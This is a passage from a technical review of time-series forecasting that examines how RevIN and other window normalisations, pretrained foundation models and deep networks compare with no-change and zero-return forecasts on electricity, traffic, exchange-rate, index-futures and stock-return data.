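An ablation removes or replaces one component at a time. Berthelier and colleagues used PatchTST, a Transformer that cuts each window into short segments, and kept its design and training settings fixed while they varied the normalisation. These are the mean squared errors for forecasts of 24 steps from windows of 168, averaged over five training runs:

| Data | No normalisation | Training-set scaling | RevIN | RevIN without $\alpha$ and $\beta$ |
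|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 61.16 | 23.55 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Solar power | 2.74 | 2.35 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| Traffic | 14.44 | 6.51 | 7.30 | 7.30 |

On electricity data, RevIN's squared error was 96% lower than that of training-set scaling. But the test windows came from new users (customers or sensors absent from the training data) and later dates. Electricity customers differ greatly in how much they consume, so a single training mean and standard deviation cannot suit them all.

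A second test kept the same users and changed only the dates, which is closer to forecasting a single index. On electricity, training-set scaling had an error of 20.56, compared with 8.52 for RevIN. This 59% reduction is still large, but smaller than in the first test. On traffic, training-set scaling again had the lower error, at 6.96 compared with 8.10 for RevIN.

Without normalisation, PatchTST did not converge on the electricity data, so its errors there are weak evidence of the effect of distribution shift. A network that never learned the training data will do badly on the test data even if the distribution has not shifted.

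Berthelier and colleagues used no stock data. Their real series have strong daily cycles, which an index lacks. Their synthetic series are more like a rising index in that they follow a trend, with waves around steadily rising or falling lines. With windows of 40 steps and forecasts of 10, the squared error on the synthetic series was about 1,500 with training-set scaling and 4.3 with RevIN. But the lines never shift, so the experiment includes no permanent shocks.

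Kim and colleagues plotted forecasts for a Nasdaq dataset, including the closing price, as an obviously non-stationary example, but plotting forecasts of a trending series gives only weak evidence of forecasting skill.

#### Why RevIN lost on traffic

Berthelier and colleagues suggest that RevIN did worse on traffic because it moved the training and test windows further apart. They measured a distance between the two periods of 0.32 for raw windows and 0.92 for windows scaled by RevIN. But training-set scaling raised the distance to 1.39 and still gave the best forecasts.

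The distance measure depends on the units of the data. Training-set scaling multiplied both the distance between periods and the distance between groups of sensors by about 4.3, as a change of units would. The distances therefore do not explain the result.

A more likely reason is that the level of traffic is informative. The data measure the share of time that vehicles occupy each stretch of road, which keeps returning to the same range. A high mean in a window indicates a busy road, and RevIN removes that information from the network's input.

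#### The affine layer and the training loss

The affine layer made no noticeable difference on any dataset. Li, Shao and colleagues (2025) found the same with four other networks in *APT*. On exchange rates, those networks' average squared error was 0.004 higher with the layer. Since $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same for every window, they add little to what the network's own weights can already do.

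The scale used to compute the training loss mattered more. Kim and colleagues compute the loss after restoring the original units. When Berthelier and colleagues computed it on the rescaled values instead, the error on the electricity data, still measured in the original units, fell from 0.93 to 0.59. The errors on the solar power and traffic data hardly changed. Berthelier and colleagues think the network generalises better when small and large electricity users have equal weight.

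After an index has grown fivefold, the same percentage error produces a squared error in points 25 times as large as before. Training with a squared-error loss in index points therefore makes the network fit mainly the most recent, highest part of the training data.

### The window mean and the latest level

RevIN adds back the mean of the window, but the no-change forecast is the latest level. In the example above, a network output of zero gives a forecast of 6,060 points, 70 below the latest level. To reproduce the no-change forecast, the network has to output 1.29, the same value as its last input.

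The size of this gap on a random walk follows from how long each shock stays in the window. A shock that arrives on day $j$ is present in full in the last level but in only $L-j+1$ of the $L$ values that make up the mean. The fraction missing from the mean is $(j-1)/L$. Since the shocks are independent, their squared contributions add up:

$$\text{Var}(x_L-\mu_x) = \frac{\sigma^2}{L^2}\left(1^2+2^2+\dots+(L-1)^2\right) = \frac{(L-1)(2L-1)}{6L}\,\sigma^2$$

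If a series follows a random walk, the gap between its latest level and the window mean has a variance of 1.2 times the daily shock variance for a five-day window and about 31.5 times for a 96-day window. In the 96-day window, the latest level is therefore typically 5.6 standard deviations of the daily shock away from the mean. A network that always output zero after normalisation would forecast the window mean, and its one-step RMSE would be 5.7 times that of the no-change forecast.

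Small imperfections raise the error much less. If a network with a 96-day window restores 95% of the gap, its RMSE is about 4% above that of the no-change forecast. With a five-day window, its RMSE is only 0.15% higher.

The advantage of window normalisation over training-set scaling is that the gap between the index and the mean used for scaling doesn't widen as the index climbs. Suppose an index is at 6,000 points, with daily shocks of 60 points and a training mean of 2,000. A network that shrinks its forecast 5% of the way towards the training mean will be 200 points too low, but the same shrinkage towards the mean of a 96-day window typically causes an error of 17 points.

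#### Anchoring on the latest value

A forecaster can avoid the problem by subtracting the window's last value instead of its mean. *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduces NLinear, a model that subtracts the last value from every value in the window, applies one linear layer, and adds the last value back. The layer then has to forecast only the change from the last value, as it would with a shortcut that has a fixed weight of 1.

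Networks do not always learn to use the latest value on their own. Zeng and colleagues shuffled the values in each input window, using daily exchange rates of eight countries from 1990 to 2016. For forecasts of up to 96 days, a Transformer called FEDformer had a squared error of 0.161 with the values in order and 0.160 with them shuffled, so its forecasts can hardly have depended on which value came last. Shuffling raised the error of a plain linear layer from 0.080 to 0.133.

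On a random walk, forecasting the next 96 days with the mean of the previous 96 gives an average squared error about 65% higher than the no-change forecast. For these exchange rates, that error would be about 0.134, so FEDformer did no better than the window mean. FEDformer does not use RevIN, but RevIN would not have supplied the missing information, because a window's mean and standard deviation do not depend on the order of its values.

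The exchange-rate benchmark is also useful because Zeng and colleagues included the no-change forecast, which they call Repeat. These are squared errors on rescaled data:

| Forecast | 96 days | 192 days | 336 days | 720 days | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.081 | 0.167 | 0.305 | 0.823 | 0.344 |
| NLinear | 0.089 | 0.180 | 0.331 | 1.033 | 0.408 |
| DLinear | 0.081 | 0.157 | 0.305 | 0.643 | 0.297 |
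| FEDformer | 0.148 | 0.271 | 0.460 | 1.195 | 0.519 |

NLinear starts from the no-change forecast and makes it less accurate at every horizon. Starting from that forecast protects a model against drift in the level, but the model's fitted weights can still pick up patterns that do not recur.

DLinear, which applies separate linear layers to a moving average and to the remainder, beat the no-change forecast on average. Nearly all of its lead comes from the 720-day horizon. The dataset has only 7,588 days, so the test period contains very few non-overlapping periods of that length, and one or two long currency trends could decide the result.

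Anchoring on the latest value makes forecasts less accurate when that value contains temporary noise. For white noise around a constant level, it doubles the error variance, as over-differencing does, whereas anchoring on the mean of 96 values increases the variance by only about 1%. The window mean is therefore a reasonable anchor for a noisy series that stays near one level. The latest value is better for a stock index, because most of each day's move is permanent.

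### What normalisation discards

Two windows that differ only in level and scale become the same input, as the windows around 6,060 and 1,212 points did. This causes over-stationarisation. RevIN restores the level and spread to the forecast only after the network has computed the forecast's shape without them.

Berthelier and colleagues illustrate the harm with a signal that cannot rise above a fixed limit. A climb that starts far below the limit can continue and an identical climb just beneath it must stop, but the two look the same after window scaling. *Exploring Over-stationarization in Deep Learning-based Bus/Tram Arrival Time Prediction* (2025) raises the same objection to normalisation in public transport forecasting, and restores the missing information within the predictor instead of only at its output.

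To remedy this, *Non-stationary Transformers* feeds each window's statistics back into the attention layers, where a Transformer weighs the points in a window against one another. On the exchange-rate benchmark, a plain Transformer had an average squared error of 1.425. RevIN reduced it to 0.567, and the version with restored statistics reduced it to 0.461. A no-change forecast had a lower error than all three, at 0.344.

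For a stock index forecast, the size of this loss depends on how much the level helps predict the next change. If the index has a unit root, the level doesn't help, so the forecast loses nothing. Even if the index returned slowly to a trend line, the loss would make little difference to next-day forecasts.

Losing information about volatility is more likely to harm forecasts. A window with daily moves of 0.2% and one with moves of 3% can look identical after scaling. If sharp falls tended to reverse in turbulent markets but not in calm ones, a network with RevIN could not distinguish the two cases.

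The standard deviation of the levels is also a poor measure of volatility, because it depends on the direction of daily moves as well as their size. The windows 100, 101, 102, 103, 104 and 100, 101, 100, 101, 100 both move by one point a day, but their standard deviations are 1.58 and 0.55. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore turns a one-point move into 0.63 in the first window and 1.83 in the second.

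Li and colleagues try to use the calendar to restore lost context. Their add-on module, APT, replaces the fixed $\alpha$ and $\beta$ with values that depend on the time of day and the day of the week. Electricity use and traffic follow such schedules closely, but adding APT to RevIN also lowered the squared error on exchange rates. The error fell from 0.587 to 0.460 with the Transformer model Informer and from 0.468 to 0.416 with another Transformer, iTransformer.

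Calendar information is unlikely to explain these gains, because exchange-rate data are daily, so the time of day never varies and only the weekday is left. APT also trains for extra epochs, which may account for part of the improvement.

### A changed relation between past and future

Window scaling can make the inputs look alike in every decade, but it cannot make the same input lead to the same outcome. Berthelier and colleagues describe the link between a past window $x$ and the future window $y$ by two numbers:

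$$\delta = \frac{\mu_y-\mu_x}{\sigma_x}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma_y}{\sigma_x}$$

$\delta$ is the change in mean, measured in standard deviations of the past window, and $\lambda$ is the ratio of the spreads. They say Kim and colleagues assumed that the statistics of the two windows differ by a roughly constant amount. In the real datasets, $\delta$ and $\lambda$ varied widely, even for a single user.

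Normalisation does not change either number, because neither depends on the level or units of the series. For solar power, the distance between their training-period and test-period values was 0.29 whether the data were raw, scaled using the training set or normalised with RevIN.

However, $\delta$ can vary even when the relation has not changed. A random walk follows a fixed rule, yet with past and future windows of 96 days each, the difference between the two means has a standard deviation 8 times that of a daily shock. If daily shocks have a standard deviation of 1%, that is 8%, while a drift of 0.03% a day shifts the difference by only about 3%. Most of the variation in $\delta$ on an index would therefore come from unpredictable shocks.

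In a true change, rises might tend to continue in one period and reverse in the next. A network trained on the first period would keep forecasting that rises will continue. With RevIN, its inputs would still look normal, so a check for unusual inputs would not detect the change.

Berthelier and colleagues gave the output step a scale and shift separate from those of the input step. On synthetic data with a constant $\delta$ and $\lambda$ for each group of users, this lowered the error by about 15%, as long as the new weights started at values estimated from the training data. It did not work on real datasets, where $\delta$ and $\lambda$ are not constant.

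Jibao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Inner-Instance Normalization for Time Series Forecasting*, propose two other fixes. One learns a separate offset for every position in the past and future windows. On a rising index, early values in a window tend to lie below its mean and late values above it, and the offsets can correct for this pattern. But they stay fixed after training, so in a falling market they would still add the average rise learned from the training data.

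Their other method predicts the mean of the future window from the past levels, along with a scale for each future step. For a random walk, the best prediction of that mean is the latest level, so a linear version of the method could learn to predict that level. But the prediction uses unscaled levels, so a small error in its weights would restore some of the sensitivity to new levels that RevIN removes.

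Both methods allow the future window to differ from the past one in ways learnable from the training data, but neither can account for a relation that first appears in the test period.

### Window scaling on share prices

Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Distribution Shift in Stock Price Data via Return-Volatility Normalization*, adapted the idea to individual shares. Their method, ReVol, works on log returns. It subtracts an estimate of the average return in the window, $\hat m$, and divides by an estimate of the volatility, $\hat\sigma$. The network forecasts the next scaled return, $\hat\epsilon$, and ReVol converts it into a price:

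$$\hat S_{T+1} = S_T\, e^{\hat m + \hat\sigma\hat\epsilon}$$

Here $S_T$ is the latest closing price, so the forecast is anchored on it. The scale measures daily moves instead of the spread of price levels. To estimate $\hat m$ and $\hat\sigma$, ReVol uses a weighted average that can reduce the influence of days with exceptional moves.

Lee and colleagues compared methods by the correlation between forecast and actual returns on the last 20% of each dataset, averaged over ten runs. These are the results for a Transformer-based network called DTML:

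| Market | Shares | Plain network | RevIN | ReVol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 178 | 0.016 | 0.010 | 0.018 |
| China | 171 | 0.013 | 0.030 | 0.048 |
| United Kingdom | 21 | −0.004 | 0.013 | 0.095 |
| South Korea | 220 | 0.006 | 0.023 | 0.035 |

The plain network already received ratios of prices instead of price levels, so its inputs did not drift with the market. RevIN raised the correlation in three markets and lowered it in the United States, where the data cover the longest period, from 2003 to 2022. ReVol did better than RevIN in all four markets.

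All these correlations are small. With a correlation of 0.018, the forecasts explain about 0.03% of the variance of returns, and even with ideal rescaling they would reduce the RMSE by less than 0.02% compared with a constant forecast. The United Kingdom's correlation of 0.095 corresponds to a reduction of about 0.45%, but it is based on only 21 shares.

Lee and colleagues' other two measures are a rank correlation and the Sharpe ratio, which divides a trading strategy's average return by its volatility. The no-change forecast has no score on either correlation, because it predicts a zero return for every share on every day. Comparing a model with it would require an error measure such as RMSE.

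## Forecasting returns instead of levels

Converting index levels to log returns removes the drift from a network's inputs. The no-change forecast then becomes a forecast of zero return, and the network can beat it only by predicting part of the next change. For stock indices, the predictable part is very small.

### What an R² of 0.5% does to the RMSE

Let $m$ be the part of a return $r$ that past information predicts. The remainder is uncorrelated with $m$, so the two variances add up, and no forecast can explain a larger share of the variance than

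$$R^2_{\max} = \frac{\text{Var}(m)}{\text{Var}(r)}$$

Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin (2026), in *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting*, note that published out-of-sample values for shares are typically below 1%. The usual measure compares a forecast $\hat r_t$ with a forecast of zero:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (r_t - \hat r_t)^2}{\sum r_t^2}$$

A positive R² means that the forecast had a lower squared error than the zero forecast. The ratio of the forecast's RMSE to the zero forecast's is $\sqrt{1-R^2}$, so an R² of 0.5% means an RMSE 0.25% lower. On the S&P 500 test days of Sitaula and Opitz, whose networks forecast index levels, a reduction of that size would take the RMSE from the no-change forecast's 53.16 points to 53.03. If returns and forecasts follow a normal distribution, an R² of 0.5% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.07 between them,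 and the forecast gets the direction right 52.3% of the time.

An improvement this small takes years to confirm. If returns have variance $\sigma^2$, the forecast's squared error is lower than the zero forecast's by $R^2\sigma^2$ on average, but the difference varies from day to day with a standard deviation of about $2\sigma^2\sqrt{R^2}$. Over $n$ days, the Diebold-Mariano statistic therefore has a typical size of

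$$\frac{\sqrt{n R^2}}{2}$$

With an R² of 0.5%, the expected t-statistic reaches 2 after 3,200 trading days, or about 13 years, and about half of all samples would still fall short. A single monthly return series would need 267 years, which is why researchers who use monthly data pool thousands of stocks.

### Pretrained models on index futures

A time-series foundation model is a neural network already trained on a large collection of series, often from many fields. A user can apply it to a new series without adjusting its weights, which researchers call zero-shot forecasting. According to the review *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026), three of these models had a lower average loss on GIFT-Eval, a general benchmark, than every statistical or neural baseline tested.

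In *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?*, Upadhyay (2026) tested the foundation models Chronos-Bolt, Chronos-2, TimesFM 2.5, Moirai 2.0 and TiRex on Nasdaq-100 and S&P 500 futures. These futures are contracts to trade the index at an agreed price on a later date, and their prices follow the index closely. Each model received the latest 400 one-minute values and forecast the log return over the next 5, 30, 60 or 120 minutes.

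The study compared four forms of input:

- **Prices.** The model receives the price series itself.
- **Log returns.** The model receives one-minute log returns and forecasts a median return for each future minute. The sum of these medians is the forecast.
- **Volatility-scaled returns.** Each log return is first divided by a running estimate of volatility, and the forecast is multiplied by the latest estimate.
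- **Volume clock.** Each value covers a fixed number of traded contracts (111 for the Nasdaq-100 and 321 for the S&P 500) instead of one minute, so busy periods produce more values.

#### A plan fixed in advance

Five models, four inputs, four horizons and two markets make 160 combinations. Even if every combination were exactly as accurate as the no-change forecast, about four would by chance have a 95% interval entirely on the favourable side.

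To guard against this, Upadhyay fixed the models, data periods and pass rules on 2 November 2026, and made all later development choices on data from 2023 and 2024. The test data ran from January 2025 to April 2026 for the S&P 500 and to May 2026 for the Nasdaq-100. Upadhyay opened the test data once, on 4 November. To pass, a combination needed an MAE at least 0.5% below that of the no-change forecast, and the interval for the ratio of the two MAEs had to be entirely below 1.

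The safeguards were weaker than public registration. Upadhyay stored digital fingerprints of the plan locally, did not keep its earlier versions, and had seen the mean and standard deviation of the test returns before finalizing it. This would matter more if the study had reported a success, since the usual worry is that a researcher adjusts a plan until a result passes.

#### Results

These are the ranges of the models' MAE divided by the no-change forecast's MAE:

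| Input | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | 1.019 | 1.145 |
| Log returns or volatility-scaled returns | 1.007 | 2.07 |
| Volume clock | 1.07 | 139 |

None of the 160 combinations beat the no-change forecast. Every interval lay entirely above 1, so the models were measurably worse. In both markets, a test of whether the best combination beat the no-change forecast by more than luck gave a p-value of 1.000. None of 120 combinations beat the no-change forecast on a second test set of 39 days from September and October 2026, after every model had been released.

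Chronos-2 came closest to matching the no-change forecast when it used log returns at five minutes, with error ratios of 1.007 on the S&P 500 and 1.009 on the Nasdaq-100. But at 30 minutes and beyond, four of the five models had larger errors with log returns and volatility-scaled returns than with prices. Moirai's error with log returns at 120 minutes was about twice that of the no-change forecast.

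Adding up many one-minute forecasts may explain part of this. An error of 0.001% a minute in the same direction adds up to 0.005% over five minutes and 0.12% over 120. The median move of the Nasdaq-100 in the 2023–2024 data was 0.049% over five minutes and 0.247% over 120, so the accumulated error grows from about a tenth of the median move to about half. A constant bias cannot be the whole explanation, because subtracting the average forecast made no difference.

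The size of the forecasts matters even when they contain no information. If returns have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and an unrelated forecast has one of $k\sigma$, both normally distributed, the MAE ratio is

$$\sqrt{1+k^2}$$

A ratio of 1.007 corresponds to forecasts about 12% as variable as the returns. Upadhyay also tested Kronos, a model trained on more than 12 billion records of financial prices. Its forecasts were about 1.5 times as variable as actual returns, which would give a ratio of 1.80 if they were pure noise. Its ratio on the Nasdaq-100 at 30 minutes was 1.72.

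Shrinking the forecasts helped, as expected. When Upadhyay rescaled each set of forecasts to fit the 2023–2024 data as well as possible, the best ratios fell to between 0.9965 and 1.002. These results are close to that of the no-change forecast, and they fall short of the required 0.5% improvement even with the scale chosen in hindsight. A linear regression on the same inputs scored between 0.994 and 1.002, and no pretrained model improved on it.

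In another check, Upadhyay gave each real one-minute return a random sign, which removes any pattern in direction. The models predicted moves of about the same size as before, with about the same error.

#### A correlation that rewards noise

Some measures made the same forecasts look skilful. On the Nasdaq-100 at 30 minutes, Kronos's forecasts had an average within-day rank correlation of 0.188 with the outcomes, but a simple forecast that the price would return to its average of the previous 400 minutes scored 0.348.

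A random walk produces such scores without any predictability. Suppose that a forecaster makes two forecasts in a day and always predicts a lower return when the price is higher. If the price rises between the two forecasts, the first outcome is a gain, and the first forecast is also the higher of the two because the price was then lower. The pair looks like a success, although the first forecast contained no information about the rise. For $n$ one-step forecasts a day, Upadhyay proved that the expected covariance within a day is

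$$\frac{\sigma^2(n-1)}{2n}$$

which is positive whenever $n$ is above 1. Real Nasdaq-100 returns with random signs reproduced about 95% of the simple rule's score. When all days were pooled, the correlation was −0.026 for the rule and −0.032 for Kronos.

### What the futures test could have missed

To find out which patterns the test could detect, Upadhyay planted a pattern in artificial series. These kept the size of every real one-minute move, but each move repeated the direction of the previous one with a chosen probability. The pattern counted as detected if a forecast had a lower MAE than the no-change forecast, a significantly lower squared error and a significant rank correlation. The table counts detections in 11 series for each setting, with 2,000 forecasts per series. The informed forecaster knows the planted rule.

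| Market and horizon | Chance of repeating direction | Informed forecaster | Linear regression | TiRex | Chronos-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq-100, 5 minutes | 70% | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Nasdaq-100, 5 minutes | 80% | 11 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| S&P 500, 5 minutes | 80% | 11 | 11 | 6 | 2 |
| Nasdaq-100, 30 minutes | 80% | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The models had partial success that did not meet the strict definition of detection. With an 80% chance of repetition, the five models' MAE at five minutes was mostly 2% to 5% below the no-change forecast's, compared with 7% to 9% for the informed forecaster. The regression had an advantage because it was trained on series with the planted rule, whereas the pretrained models had to recognise the rule from 400 values.

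The pattern is harder for any forecaster to use at 30 minutes. With an 80% chance of repetition, the expected direction weakens to 0.6 of its previous strength each minute. If all moves were the same size, the predictable part would grow only from 1.38 one-minute moves after five minutes to 1.50 after 30, while the unpredictable part would grow about 2.4-fold. At 30 minutes, the informed forecaster's MAE was only about 1% below the no-change forecast's, and TiRex and Chronos-2 did 7% to 12% worse than no change.

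When the chance of repetition was below about 60%, even the informed forecaster rarely passed. For moves of equal size, a 60% chance gives an R² of about 0.9% at five minutes. By the formula for the Diebold-Mariano statistic, detecting an R² that small takes about 1,800 forecasts, close to the 2,000 in each series. If real returns contained a pattern with an R² of 0.5%, the experiment would therefore probably miss it. The pretrained models' forecasts of real returns were still clearly worse than predicting no change, though a better forecaster might find a pattern.

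The results do not rule out a profit either. Upadhyay calculated what a trader would have earned by following the direction of each forecast. The 95% interval included gains above trading costs for 60% of the Nasdaq-100 combinations and 29% of the S&P 500 ones.

A promising correlation with returns can easily disappear in later data. Kronos's daily forecasts for the Nasdaq-100 had a rank correlation of 0.116 with the next session's return over 349 test sessions (p = 0.015). Trading on them earned $4,682 per contract, compared with $13,587 from always betting on a rise. In the 119 sessions of the later test set, the correlation was −0.008.

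### Pretrained models on individual shares

Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin found a more favourable ranking when forecasting daily returns of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and Meta. They compared six pretrained models with five networks trained separately on each share's history up to August 2024. Every model received 512 past returns and forecast returns for the next 20 trading days, in ten test windows that ended in February 2026. The models forecast both simple percentage returns and log returns for each of the five shares, which made ten tasks.

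A pretrained model had the lowest MAE in eight of the ten tasks. In most of these tasks, however, no model beat the zero-return forecast, and in six tasks even the best model did worse. Only two of the published comparisons showed a significant improvement over the zero-return forecast: Chronos on Amazon and Moirai on Alphabet, both with a p-value of 0.042. The table of tests has ten rows, so a standard correction for ten tests would require a p-value below 0.005. Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin call the significant cases exploratory.

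The result for Alphabet is also suspiciously good. Moirai's MAE was 23% below that of the zero forecast. If returns were normally distributed, that would mean an R² of about 40%, compared with the less than 1% expected in the paper's discussion.

The scores show other signs of a problem. On Apple's simple returns, TimesFM had a lower MAE than Chronos, 0.0104 against 0.0121, yet it scored 3.2% worse than the zero forecast while Chronos scored 0.7% better. If both models were tested on the same days, this reversal could arise only because the paper averages the scores over ten windows. Alternatively, the models may have been tested on different days, which would make the count of wins unreliable.

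### Monthly returns on thousands of stocks

The best evidence that networks can beat a zero forecast comes from data on many companies. Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2018), in *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, forecast monthly returns minus the Treasury bill rate for nearly 30,000 US stocks from 1957 to 2016. Their 920 inputs combined 94 characteristics of each company, such as its size and recent returns, with eight economic series and industry indicators.

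They trained the first models on 1957–1974, used 1975–1986 for validation and tested on 1987–2016, refitting once a year. These are the out-of-sample R² values against a forecast of zero excess return:

| Method | All stocks | Largest 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, all inputs | −3.46% | −11.28% |
| Linear regression, three inputs | 0.16% | 0.31% |
| Network, one hidden layer | 0.33% | 0.49% |
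| Network, three hidden layers | 0.40% | 0.70% |
| Network, five hidden layers | 0.36% | 0.64% |

The networks beat the zero forecast, with an R² of 0.40%. Their RMSE was only 0.2% lower than that of the zero forecast, but their R² was more than twice that of the three-input regression. The gain also appears among the largest companies, which suggests that it does not come only from small, rarely traded shares.

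A forecast of zero was a demanding benchmark. Gu and colleagues found that measuring against each stock's historical average return instead would raise the R² values by about three percentage points, because those averages are very noisy forecasts.

A small R² can be valuable to an investor who spreads it over many stocks, because much of the unpredictable part of their returns averages out. A portfolio that bought the tenth of stocks with the highest network forecasts and sold short the tenth with the lowest, weighting larger companies more heavily, had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.35. *Residual Learning in Empirical Asset Pricing* (Peng and Wang, 2026) used a similar design with data to 2023. The same kind of portfolio reached 2.07 using deep networks with shortcuts between layers, and 0.89 using equally deep networks without them.

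#### From stocks back to the index

Gu and colleagues also combined the stock forecasts into a forecast of the S&P 500. Trees and neural networks had a monthly R² of 1.08% to 1.80%, higher than for individual stocks because much of the noise in single companies' returns cancels out in the index.

Part of this may simply reflect the average rise of the market. Buying and holding the index had an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.51, or 0.147 a month. Someone who had known the average excess return in advance, and forecast it every month, would have achieved an R² against zero of

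$$\frac{0.147^2}{1+0.147^2} \approx 2.1\%$$

If the index R² is measured against a forecast of zero, as the stock R² is, a value of 1.80% is not by itself evidence that the networks could predict when the market would rise. Using their forecasts to adjust investment in the index raised the Sharpe ratio from 0.51 to 0.77, which is better evidence. But the standard error of a Sharpe ratio over 30 years is nearly 0.2, so this increase is only suggestive.

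#### Ranking as a way to remove drift

Many company characteristics drift as an index does. A company that counted as large in 1960 would be small by today's standards. Gu and colleagues dealt with this by ranking all stocks on each characteristic every month and converting the ranks to a scale from −1 to 1. For $N$ stocks, one such conversion is

$$c = \frac{2 \times \text{rank}}{N+1} - 1$$

If companies are ranked by size and the ranks are spaced evenly between −1 and 1, four companies with market values of $1 billion, $2 billion, $5 billion and $10 billion receive −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. These numbers stay the same if every market value later grows thirtyfold. Apart from ties, each characteristic has the same evenly spread distribution every month, so a network trained on the 1970s never receives a company size outside its training range.

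Instance normalisation compares a value with values from other dates in the same series, whereas ranking compares it with other companies' values on the same date. Ranking is therefore useless for a single index, which has nothing to be ranked against and would always receive a value of zero.

Ranking also discards changes that affect all companies together. If every share becomes twice as expensive relative to its earnings, the ranks stay the same. The eight economic series can supply some of that information, but these series cannot be ranked, as Peng and Wang explain, because each has the same value for every stock in a given month. Some, such as the Treasury-bill rate, move slowly and can still move outside the range of values in the training data.

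### Training from scratch on financial data

General-purpose pretrained models might forecast returns poorly because they were trained mostly on other kinds of data. Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025) tested this in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* by comparing pretrained models in their original form, the same models after fine-tuning (further training) on financial returns, and models of the same families trained on returns from scratch. Each model forecast the next day's excess return on US stocks from 2001 to 2023, using only past returns.

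These results come from the November 2026 revision and use 512-day windows. The portfolio buys the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts, shorts the tenth with the lowest, and weights companies equally. CatBoost is a model built from decision trees.

| Model | R² | Correct direction | Sharpe ratio before costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | −0.03% | 51.16% | 6.39 |
| Chronos, original | −1.37% | 51.01% | 2.92 |
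| Chronos, fine-tuned | −1.89% | 50.27% | −0.32 |
| Chronos, from scratch | −0.59% | 51.36% | 5.42 |
| TimesFM, original | −2.80% | 49.82% | −0.18 |
| TimesFM, fine-tuned | −146.79% | 49.97% | −0.73 |
| TimesFM, from scratch | −14.75% | 51.12% | 3.61 |

Training from scratch greatly improved the portfolios, even though the version of Chronos trained this way was much smaller than the original in the table. Yet every R² in the table is negative, so no model there beat a forecast of zero. Chronos trained from scratch had an RMSE about 0.3% higher than that of the zero forecast.

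A model can rank stocks well and still have a negative R², because ranking ignores the size of the forecasts. If two stocks return 1% and −1% and a model forecasts 6% and 4%, it ranks them correctly, but both errors are five times as large as those of a zero forecast. In an extreme case, a pretrained model called Toto had an R² of −110.78% and a Sharpe ratio of 6.10.

TimesFM performed better when Rahimikia and colleagues trained it on global returns and company characteristics instead of US returns alone. Its R² rose by 13.47 percentage points, to about −1.3%, and its Sharpe ratio reached 7.62. Adding artificial series instead of company characteristics gave similar gains, so the amount and variety of data seem to matter as well as the data's financial content.

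These Sharpe ratios are for portfolios traded daily with no trading costs. At the highest cost Rahimikia and colleagues considered, 0.40%, every model in their cost tables had a negative Sharpe ratio. The portfolios also depended heavily on smaller companies. When larger companies had more weight, the Sharpe ratio of Chronos trained from scratch fell from 5.42 to 1.04.

The weakness of fine-tuning also appears outside finance. Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025), in *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?*, forecast one household's daily electricity use. A network with fewer than 50,000 weights, trained from scratch, had a lower MAE (4.28) than a fine-tuned TimesFM with over 500 million weights (4.49).

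### Returns can still be non-stationary

Even without a unit root, returns can change in their variance or in their relation to past data.

#### Changing variance

Large moves tend to follow large moves, in either direction, and calm days tend to follow calm days. A simple description treats each return as a random shock $\varepsilon_t$ with variance 1, multiplied by the current volatility:

$$r_t = \sigma_t\varepsilon_t, \qquad \sigma_t^2 = 0.95\,\sigma_{t-1}^2 + 0.05\,r_{t-1}^2$$

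The second equation is the running volatility estimate that Upadhyay used to scale returns. If the current estimate is 1 and the next move is 5, the estimate rises to $\sqrt{0.95+1.25}$, or about 1.48. The weight of that move in the estimated variance then halves about every 14 periods.

A series with volatility clustering can still be stationary, since its variance may keep returning to a fixed long-run average. But a training period of a few years can be much calmer than the test period, and the long-run average may also change. The network is then tested on returns of a size it rarely saw in training, even though the returns have no trend. Squared-error loss also gives volatile periods more weight in training, so a period with moves three times as large counts nine times as much.

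Dividing returns by recent volatility reduces both problems but does not make the direction of the next return predictable. If the expected return is always zero, a forecast of zero has the lowest expected squared error, however much the variance changes.

Volatility itself is easier to forecast, although a pretrained model may add nothing here either. At five minutes, Moirai's loss with volatility-scaled returns was 2.9% lower than that of HAR, a standard linear volatility model, on the Nasdaq-100 and 1.9% lower on the S&P 500. Upadhyay then tested the running volatility estimate alone, which was already part of Moirai's input, and found that it was more accurate than Moirai, with losses 4.5% and 3.2% lower than HAR's.

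#### Changing relations

A pattern in returns can weaken when traders discover it. If shares that fell last week tend to recover this week, traders who buy them early push the price up sooner and leave less of the recovery for others. The survey *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) cites McLean and Pontiff (2016), who found that returns from published predictors were lower after the original sample ended, and lower still after publication. Overfitting could explain the decline before publication, while the further decline afterward is consistent with traders acting on the research.

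*Cross-Sectional Heterogeneity in LSTM Networks for Financial Time Series* (Döbelt, 2026) studies LSTM networks over a longer period. The networks used 60 daily returns to predict whether each S&P 500 stock would do better than that day's median stock, a target that removes moves common to the whole market. The forecasts relied mainly on short-term reversals and on the tendency of strong industries to stay strong.

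A portfolio based on the forecasts did best in the late 1990s. With the partial exception of 2020, no year from 2009 to 2024 came close to those returns. Döbelt trained a new network for each test year on the three years before it, so outdated weights are unlikely to explain the decline.
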